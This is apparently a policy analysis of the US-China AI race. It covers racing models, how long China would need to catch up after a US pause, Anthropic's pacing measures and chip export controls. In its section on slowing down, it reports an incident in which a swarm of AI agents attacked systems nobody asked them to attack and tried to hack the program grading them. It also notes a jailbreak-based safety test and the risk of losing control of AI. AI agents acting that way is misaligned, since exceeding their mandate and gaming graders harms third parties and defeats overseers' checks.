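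It is also unclear how much time a lab saves by taking less care. In Gan's model, a lab that moved its entire 5 percent safety budget into capability research would finish the 18-month period only about two weeks sooner. In RAND's terms, *x* would be close to one half, and skipping safety research would hardly be worth it. Waiting months for test results, or pausing until researchers understand a problem, would delay a lab far more. The pressure to cut safety measures should therefore be strongest for those that make a lab wait.

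#### Is the danger shared?

How much countries share the danger from AI depends on which danger is most likely. If a country loses control of a superintelligence, people everywhere are in danger. An accident at a data center may hurt only its owner, which gives the owner a reason to be careful whatever its rival does. A new weapon mainly endangers the rival, so its owner may see that danger as a benefit of winning the race.

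Private companies may also underestimate the harm from a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about lost profits, and pacing would be easier if they also counted losses to society. A government has more reason to count those losses, since its own citizens would be among the victims. That favors government involvement, unless the government is also more hostile to the rival than the companies are.

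#### Do both sides see it alike?

RAND assumes that both countries agree about the danger. If they disagree, one optimistic government can be enough to start a race. For example, if one country rates the danger at 1 and the other at 2, the first accelerates regardless of what the second does, and the second then does best to accelerate too.

Even governments that agree may accept a high risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Xi Jinping and several heads of American AI companies have talked about losing control, but their statements don't show how much risk either government would accept to stay ahead. RAND's formula requires that number, and public statements are a poor guide to it because a country weakens its bargaining position by admitting it is afraid.

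### Does racing defeat itself?

The usual reason for racing is the belief that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is also a reason not to race, because the same power would worsen the dangers of an attack by the rival, loss of control and dictatorship at home, which Rendall and colleagues also raise. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is closer to RAND's coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma, since each side would prefer restraint if it could trust the other. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and that its benefits are smaller than supporters think. They favor cooperation and deterrence instead.

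In RAND's terms, the argument is that a bigger prize also brings a bigger danger. This is plausible, but it matters how much the danger grows. With *x* at 0.3, each extra point of difference between winning and losing adds 0.2 to the benefit of accelerating. If the prize doubles from 6 to 12, the danger has to exceed 2.4, instead of 1.2, to prevent a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that the danger grows with the prize, but not that it always grows fast enough, so someone who thinks superintelligence will be powerful and fairly easy to control can still consistently favor racing.

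*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on the speed of AGI development. Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could make relations between states more stable. In her view, the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments don't know what their rivals can do and may assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under similar uncertainty from 1945 to 1962. Getting through this period faster would leave less time for a fatal mistake. AGI could then help prevent wars by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

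Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners. Leading AI companies' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025, outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods may explain some of the change, but Brundage points out that companies kept releasing models with known or easily discovered faults. This evidence concerns competition between companies and does little to show how much of the pressure comes from China.

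Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to watch one another's progress, for example through published test results and the size of training runs, but a race gives them more reason to hide it. Kreps also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. If it takes only two or three years, as Demis Hassabis expects, that period will be short anyway, and accelerating would mainly reduce the time left for safety work. Rivals could get most of the stability Kreps hopes for by letting each other see their progress, without speeding up.

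## Can the country in the lead afford to slow down?

The United States could probably halt frontier AI development for eight months to a year before China caught up, or slow it for considerably longer. Both estimates depend on a forecasting group's judgment of how fast China would close the gap, which nobody can test unless the United States stops. They also assume that the American labs slow down together and that nobody steals their models.

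### The argument for spending a lead

The usual objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't do the same. In August 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that a federal AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump rejected the idea (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the proposal a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026), while Chinese state media called the push an American strategy to contain China.

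Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free, modifiable models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt the US at both. China is already ahead in free models, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. But slowing work on the most advanced models needn't hold back free ones, which usually trail them by months. A rule that every model must have an owner who can withdraw it would hold free models back, but a government could slow work on the most advanced models without adopting that rule.

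The best-known answer is Aschenbrenner's argument that a country far enough ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety and still finish first. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, turns this idea into a story with two endings. In one, the leading American company presses on because China is close behind, and it loses control of its AI. In the other, the US government concentrates the country's AI compute in that company, which uses its short lead to return to models that people can understand.

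In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who heads a leading lab, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident is named after one of the victims, the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

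Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models are capable enough to study. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

A year or two is longer than the US lead, since Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This helps explain why his plan also calls for keeping export controls, and why Anthropic wants the US to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei wants the US to keep some lead because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all of them Nobel Prize winners in any field.

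Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Whether the lead is long enough for the US to slow down therefore depends partly on what it hopes to achieve in that time. A year could be enough to improve security and fix known faults in current models. But if nobody learns how to control superintelligence in that year, the US will have used up its lead and still face most of the danger.

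### How long China would need to catch up

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives the main estimate of how long China would take to catch up. It puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to draw level if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a US halt would end the supply of new ones.

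Gan turns this reasoning into a formula in the economic model of a pause. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, *a*. Diffusion adds a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap in capability, *G*. So if the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by

*a* + δ*G*.

Diffusion is strongest at the start, when the follower has the most to copy, and fades as the gap closes. The follower's own research has to cover the last stretch. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives

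*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much.

Nobody has measured *u* or δ directly, but the lead and the catch-up time together determine them. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at *a* + δ*G* a month, so the lead was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. For a lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12, the ratio is 2, so *u* is about 3.9. δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13, which means diffusion closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion accounts for about 80 percent of China's progress at the start of the halt.

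With these numbers, China would close 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and need another six months to close the rest. The next table uses the square-root rule for research speed and shows the effect of changing one input while keeping the starting gap the same.

| Change | *u* | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 12 months |
| China has four times the compute, which doubles *a* | 1.95 | 8 months |
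| Diffusion is half as fast | 1.95 | 16 months |
| Both | 0.98 | 10 months |

The second and third rows have the same *u*, but slower diffusion lengthens the whole process and more compute shortens it. The simple formula leaves out growth in compute and AI's contribution to AI research. In Gan's full model, which includes both, halving diffusion gives a catch-up time of 14.9 months instead of 16.

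#### Is a year too optimistic?

Gan's model isn't evidence that China would need a year to catch up, because the year is one of its inputs. Gan took it, along with the six-month lead, from the AI Futures Project and calls the calibration illustrative. The results are quite sensitive to the lead. With a catch-up time of 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 percent of China's progress in the model if the lead is 4 months, and 58 percent if it is 8 months.

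Checked against the model, a year looks somewhat too long. In the full model, China's own research runs at only 13 percent of American speed at the same level of capability. By the square-root rule, that speed would require only 1.7 percent of American compute. China actually has about a seventh (14 percent), which would make its own research about 38 percent as fast.

Gan also ran versions of the model with faster Chinese research and slower diffusion, keeping the lead at six months. China caught up in 9.1 months when its own research was 27 percent as fast as America's, and in 7.6 months when it was 42 percent as fast. At 38 percent, it would take roughly 8 months. This assumes that Chinese labs use their compute as well as American ones do, which they probably don't, since their chips are harder to use for training. Catching up may therefore take between 8 months and a year.

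### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down keeps its lead indefinitely if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Diffusion alone cannot carry the follower past the leader, because it stops when there is nothing left to copy. If the leader's speed is *v*, the speed of the follower's own research is *a*, and the rate of diffusion is δ, the gap moves toward (*v* − *a*)/δ. When *v* is smaller than *a*, this value is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader reaches its goal first.

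In the example with a 12-month catch-up time, the US could slow to about a fifth of its former speed without ever losing the lead. At half speed, the gap would shrink toward 37 percent of its original size. After a year it would be half its original size, and China would need about 8 more months to close it if the US then stopped. The US would have reached its next level of capability six months later than otherwise.

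In Gan's full model, the US needs to keep only 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50 percent at full speed. At 0.5 percent, China overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because of the doubtful assumption about China's own research. If China does research as well as its compute suggests, the US would have to match the compute that China spends on research. That is about 7 percent of US compute if China also devotes half of its compute to research.

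In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has enough compute to slow down, because its real lead is several years of compute, not a few months of research. The US could match China's research with a small share of its chips and spend the rest on safety, security and running AI for customers. Parrack assumes the US has nine times as much compute as China, slightly more than the usual estimate of seven. If China put half its compute into research and a single American project matched it, the US would have 17 times as much left over (8.5 units to 0.5). If three American labs each matched China separately, the ratio would be 15.

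#### Slowing down can make the world less safe

The leader's pace affects only part of the danger, because China's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Gan estimates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe under several American policies, assuming China races in every case.

| American policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% |
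| 12-month pause, with all compute moved to customers | 71% |
| Capability research limited to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% |
| Limit on the risk in any month | 97% |
| AI research may use only older models | 87% |

Two of the policies are worse than racing. Both make American AI safer, but they slow it down mostly at the end, when AI is most capable and the monthly risk is highest. China can then nearly catch up while both countries have very dangerous systems, which exposes the world to the risk from both for longer. By contrast, limiting research to 5 percent of compute spreads the delay over the whole period.

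The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants most of the delay to come late, when the risk is greatest and capable AI can help with safety research. That makes sense if China can't catch up in the meantime. The group acknowledges that more time at lower capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or distill American models. The two analyses agree in that case, which is fairly close to the present situation.

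The pauses in the table differ only in how the US uses the time. A one-year pause reduces the risk from 80 percent to 71 percent if the labs only serve customers, and to 29 percent if the US uses the year for safety research. An American law that only stopped training would therefore miss most of the risk reduction that the lead makes possible.

These percentages start from the same 75 percent guess as Gan's model of racing labs, here applied to the American program alone. They also assume that the danger from both programs ends once either country reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone. If China's program instead stays dangerous until it too reaches that point, a 12-month American pause lowers the total risk only from 99 to 94 percent, and the 5 percent limit does better than the pause. The ranking of the policies is more useful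 than the percentages, but it also depends partly on when the danger ends.

### What Anthropic has done

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), describes what Anthropic has done on its own. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow down enough to get through the next stage safely. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

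Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would delay AI.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
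|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They are based on the assumption that the waits last throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The second row also uses the generous assumptions that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. By the same method, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

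In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI, six weeks is half its lead. That is a large loss for the company, but the delay still does little to postpone the date when somebody builds dangerous AI.

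Critics aren't convinced that Anthropic is giving up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, though the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic might be able to. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, because even if it took six more generations of models to reach a critical level, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

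The longer wait that Amodei proposes is a mild form of the rule in Gan's table that restricts AI research to older models, which made the world less safe when China kept racing. A delay of a few weeks would do little to help China catch up, but one of 3.5 to 5 months, most of it late in the process, would use up a large part of a six-month lead at the most dangerous time. A wait that long would be safer if the US also made its models harder to steal and copy.

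Slowing down may set a lab back less than these delays suggest. Parrack points out that accidents also take time. OpenAI lost weeks to months in the autumn of 2026 when safety problems forced it to pause training and cancel a release. A lab that avoids such setbacks by working more carefully might lose little time overall. This can justify modest precautions, but hardly a year-long halt, since no setback so far has delayed a lab by anything close to a year.

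### What could use up the lead

#### Other American labs

A single lab can't use the country's lead over China to slow down on its own. A lab that stopped for a year would fall behind its American competitors long before Chinese models caught up with it, and the frontier would keep moving. According to Fudan University's analysis, Anthropic itself believes that a lab that pauses alone falls behind without achieving its safety aims. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that both companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down on their own.

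Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explains why stopping alone can look irresponsible even to a lab that takes the danger seriously. Such a lab might put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent if it builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. Stopping would then make a good outcome less likely unless it also slowed the competitor. But every lab can believe it is safer than its competitors, and they can't all be right.

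A rule that applied to every lab would solve the problem, because each lab would keep its place. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Without such a rule, competition among American labs may also use up the country's lead over China. If each lab keeps doing just enough research to stay ahead of the others, none of them has time to spare, however far behind China is.

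China could also exploit the division of American compute among separate labs. Parrack calculates that a leading American lab now has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. But if Beijing combined its companies' compute in one project, no single American lab could be sure of having more, although the United States as a whole would still have seven times as much as China.

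#### Poor measurement

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on the US speeding up again if China is about to overtake it. The US would therefore have to notice in time. Estimates of the lead compare only released models, so the US could miss a strong model that China keeps secret.

The catch-up time is even harder to measure than the lead, since the US can observe it only by stopping. Even then, the US couldn't determine it in the first few months. In the example with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, China would close 41 percent of the gap in three months. If China made all its progress through its own research, it would close 50 percent in three months and catch up in six. Current estimates of the lead are too rough to distinguish 41 percent from 50, so the US wouldn't know whether it had nine months left or three.

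A government might also panic and end a safe pause too early. After six months, China would have closed 69 percent of the gap but would need another six months to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. A government that simply extrapolated from the first six months would expect China to catch up in less than three more. Restarting early would do less harm than being overtaken without noticing, but the race would resume with the two countries close together.

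Even perfect measurements of models might not show which country is ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities count and how a slight advantage in them becomes military power, given that manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. A country with these other strengths has less to fear from briefly losing the lead in models, unless superintelligence would outweigh them all.

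#### Stolen models

China could erase the US lead in a day by stealing model weights. Gan's formula doesn't account for this because it assumes steady diffusion. If the US halted and China stole a three-month-old model, the gap in the earlier example would halve and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8. If China stole the newest model, the catch-up time would fall to zero.

A pause makes stealing a frontier model more valuable, because the model stays at the frontier until the leader resumes development instead of going out of date within months. The labs would have to keep their best weights safe for the whole pause. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to resist a hostile government's spies, and Parrack, citing RAND, adds that they aren't on track to do so.

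Weak security is still a better reason to slow down than to hurry. A lab that races to superhuman AI without protecting it may build it for both countries. If the US used a few months to secure its labs, its lead when superhuman AI arrived could be larger than if it had never slowed down. Anthropic's delay fits this reasoning, since security is one of its two main purposes. But the benefit comes from the security work, which takes money and staff as well as time, and a pause without that work would only give spies more time.

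The US lead in compute would make the theft of a US model less damaging, because China would have to run the model on its own chips and the US could run many more copies. The extra copies would help the US with work that can be divided among them, such as searching for weaknesses in software. They would do little to contain a dangerous model that a thief ran without safeguards, because a single copy might be enough to do serious harm.

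#### A leader that never spends it

The leader might also keep its lead and never use it for safety. A month of lead is most valuable at the end of the race, so the leader always has a reason to save it for later. Anthropic faces a version of this problem. Amodei says the company can raise other labs' safety standards more effectively when it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that other labs copy the racing too. He doubts the tradeoff is worthwhile because he considers Anthropic's standards far too low.

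Money makes it harder to give up a lead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares by telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so having shareholders hasn't stopped it from giving up some of its lead, though a year-long delay would be a much harder test.

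Only the government could use the national lead to slow all the labs at once, and in the autumn of 2026 it didn't want to. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving, and that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety laws before a major incident. The attack on Hugging Face had changed Amodei's mind, but it had done little damage and didn't change Trump's.

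## Do chip export controls relieve the pressure to race or add to it?

Export controls probably give the United States more room to slow down over the next two or three years. They weaken China's ability to race but also make it more eager to, because it becomes more determined to build its own chips and less inclined to trust American offers of restraint. Whether the controls still help in 2030 depends largely on how many good AI chips China can make by then.

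### From the first controls to the November 2026 rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, imposed the first broad controls. They restricted Chinese purchases of advanced AI chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking machines, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. A year later BIS widened the controls to cover chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay just under the original limits. BIS's stated aim, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to keep China from getting technology to modernize its military. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

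The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses to export chips and some AI models' weights anywhere in the world, with countries sorted into tiers. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

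Trump restricted the H20 in April 2025 but later loosened the controls. After meeting Xi Jinping in October, he said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It capped shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American users and barred sellers from diverting factory capacity from American orders.

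Few H200s reached Chinese data centers, mainly because Beijing held them up. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington approved sales to 10 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, but around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about a fifth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies had in the spring. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China but gave no reason.

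The day before, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had filed its biggest new rule under Trump, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The rule also gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have advanced processors made abroad and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

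The limit for a "significant" amount is low, at 12 million in total processing performance. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,980 × 8 = 15,840, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s at one data center or a linked group of them. A near-frontier training run needs perhaps a hundred times as many. A Chinese company could still rent small clusters in many unconnected places, which would be useful for serving customers but not for training a large model.

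Data centers that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts systems that recommend videos or products, but this exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can train language models. Nanos and colleagues point out another gap, since Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries.

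The rule still had an immediate effect. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related data centers. Companies may comply out of caution even where BIS would struggle to catch violations.

### What the controls do to the compute gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates the effect of two possible American policies. It compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

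Under a transactional policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US would block remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. Each policy has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | US compute relative to China's, 2027 | 2030 |
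|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 12 times | 17 times |
| Strict enforcement | Strong | 12 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the US-China compute gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. The gap that year is fivefold whether US policy is lenient and Chinese production is weak, or US policy is strict and Chinese production is strong.

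The main objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips. If strict enforcement did turn weak Chinese production into strong production, the US lead in compute would be the same in 2030 as if it had sold China chips, but much larger in 2027. If Shane Legg is right that a minimal form of AGI will probably arrive before 2028, the 2027 lead matters more. If AGI takes another ten years, strict enforcement could eventually leave the US with a smaller lead than selling chips would have, because it helped Huawei grow.

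Rhodium expects a policy between the two, because Trump's advisers disagree and the administration fears Chinese retaliation. It also thinks even the transactional policy requires ending smuggling and unregulated rental. Otherwise, Chinese companies would have little reason to rent on Washington's terms.

### More time for caution

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a wider American lead would make AI safer. If Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes more care as its lead grows.

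Anthropic also sees Chinese labs as less careful than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support keeping such labs from having the best models, but they don't show that American labs would use a longer lead to be more careful.

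The paper calls for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but chip controls alone probably couldn't produce it. In the catch-up formula from the previous section, raising the compute gap from 7 times to 12 times adds only two to three months to the time China would need to catch up after an American halt, for example, raising it from 12 months to 14. The effect is small because Chinese labs get much of their progress from American methods and models. Anthropic therefore also wants the US to stop distillation. It notes that distillation takes a good deal of compute, so chip controls may slow it too, an effect the formula leaves out.

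The paper recommends tighter controls, a crackdown on distillation and more exports of American AI, but not that American labs slow down. In its favorable scenario, those labs are still releasing big advances in 2028, and democracies use the lead to set the rules for AI. Amodei linked the controls to a slower pace in his essays that autumn. As Rhodium describes the reasoning, if AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the US can risk them only if China slows down too.

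Politicians support controls for conflicting reasons. At a Senate hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "losing this race is not an option" and spoke of preserving American "dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). At the same hearing, the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wanted to stop chips from reaching the Chinese military and also to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home. A lead in compute would serve either senator's aims, but under Trump, who has rejected a slowdown, it is more likely to serve Scott's.

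### Hostility, retaliation and a closing window

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt at domination. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI and for keeping chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this proof that the US was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei is trying to hold China back even though he accepts that slowing AI will eventually require Chinese cooperation. The Chinese government has its own reasons for accusing the US of seeking domination, but Scott's talk of dominance makes the charge easy to believe.

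In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, safety equals lead divided by enmity, so controls that widen the lead by half make the leader safer only if they raise enmity by less than half. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, and it was already high before 2022, so the controls may not have added much. But they could do more harm to the chances of an agreement, because Beijing would have to believe that the US wasn't simply trying to win.

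China has also retaliated. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. The American suspension is set to end on November 9, 2026, unless it is extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025) that under the resulting bargain, America supplies its best technology while Chinese officials hand out licenses for minerals and magnets, until China no longer needs the technology.

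In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The direct harm to American labs should be small. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it barely affects the open models and papers that foreigners use most, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Rare earths give China much more leverage, because chipmakers and many other manufacturers can't quickly replace them. Each threat to restrict exports gives both countries another reason to build supply chains the other can't cut off.

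A temporary lead can also add to the pressure to race. According to Rhodium's summary, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe the US has a limited time to use its compute advantage as AI approaches full self-improvement. Amodei concludes that the US should use some of that time for safety, but a government that mainly wants to win could conclude that it should reach self-improving AI before China's factories catch up. The temptation to hurry would be strongest if Chinese production grows quickly under strict enforcement, because the American advantage would then fall from 12 times to 5 times within three years.

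China may want to speed up in response, but its options are limited. It can spend more on making its own chips, smuggle more Nvidia chips or steal finished models. None of these quickly replaces the million or so H100-equivalents that its companies were renting abroad.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the US gains more by keeping Chinese developers on American hardware. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Fortune (2025) earlier reported him saying that about half the world's AI researchers are in China. If those researchers write software for Nvidia's chips, anyone who later uses their models has a reason to buy Nvidia's chips too. Writing it for Huawei's chips would let Huawei export them along with Chinese models.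 Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome" if DeepSeek's next model ran best on Huawei first, according to a summary of the April interview in *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026).

Selling chips to China could in principle relieve the pressure to race. China would have less reason to build a rival industry, and the US could threaten to cut off supplies if China did something dangerous. But chips keep working after they are sold, so the US could withhold only future deliveries. Renting out chips through the cloud gives the US more control, because a cloud company can shut off a customer in minutes. Rhodium's transactional policy therefore suits Huang's aim better than the H200 sales did, though the US would lose more of its lead than under strict enforcement.

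The larger difficulty is that Beijing doesn't want to depend on American chips. Chhabra told senators that the only addiction Beijing would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. The H200s stuck in Hong Kong support his claim. Chinese companies were short of compute and had American permission to buy, but their own government kept most of the chips out. A defender of Huang could reply that Beijing learned from three years of bans not to rely on American supplies. That may be partly true, but it also means reopening sales now wouldn't restore the old dependence.

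Customers of American hardware don't always use American AI, either. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American chips and cloud services abroad also help Chinese models spread. When customers run Chinese models on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia still earns money, but American model developers lose customers.

#### What each company stands to gain

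Nvidia had 95 percent of the Chinese market for its chips before the controls and none by October 2025, according to its CEO, Jensen Huang. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the last quarter before those sales halted. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, treats Huang as an unreliable source promoting his company's interests.

Huang's record on smuggling supports that caution. He insisted for years that Nvidia's chips weren't being diverted to China, but he showed none of that certainty when House members questioned him in December, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He had resigned in November amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for diverting chips, and Nvidia had since reinstated him. In *Statement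 of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He still wants the world's AI to run on American technology, but now adds that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

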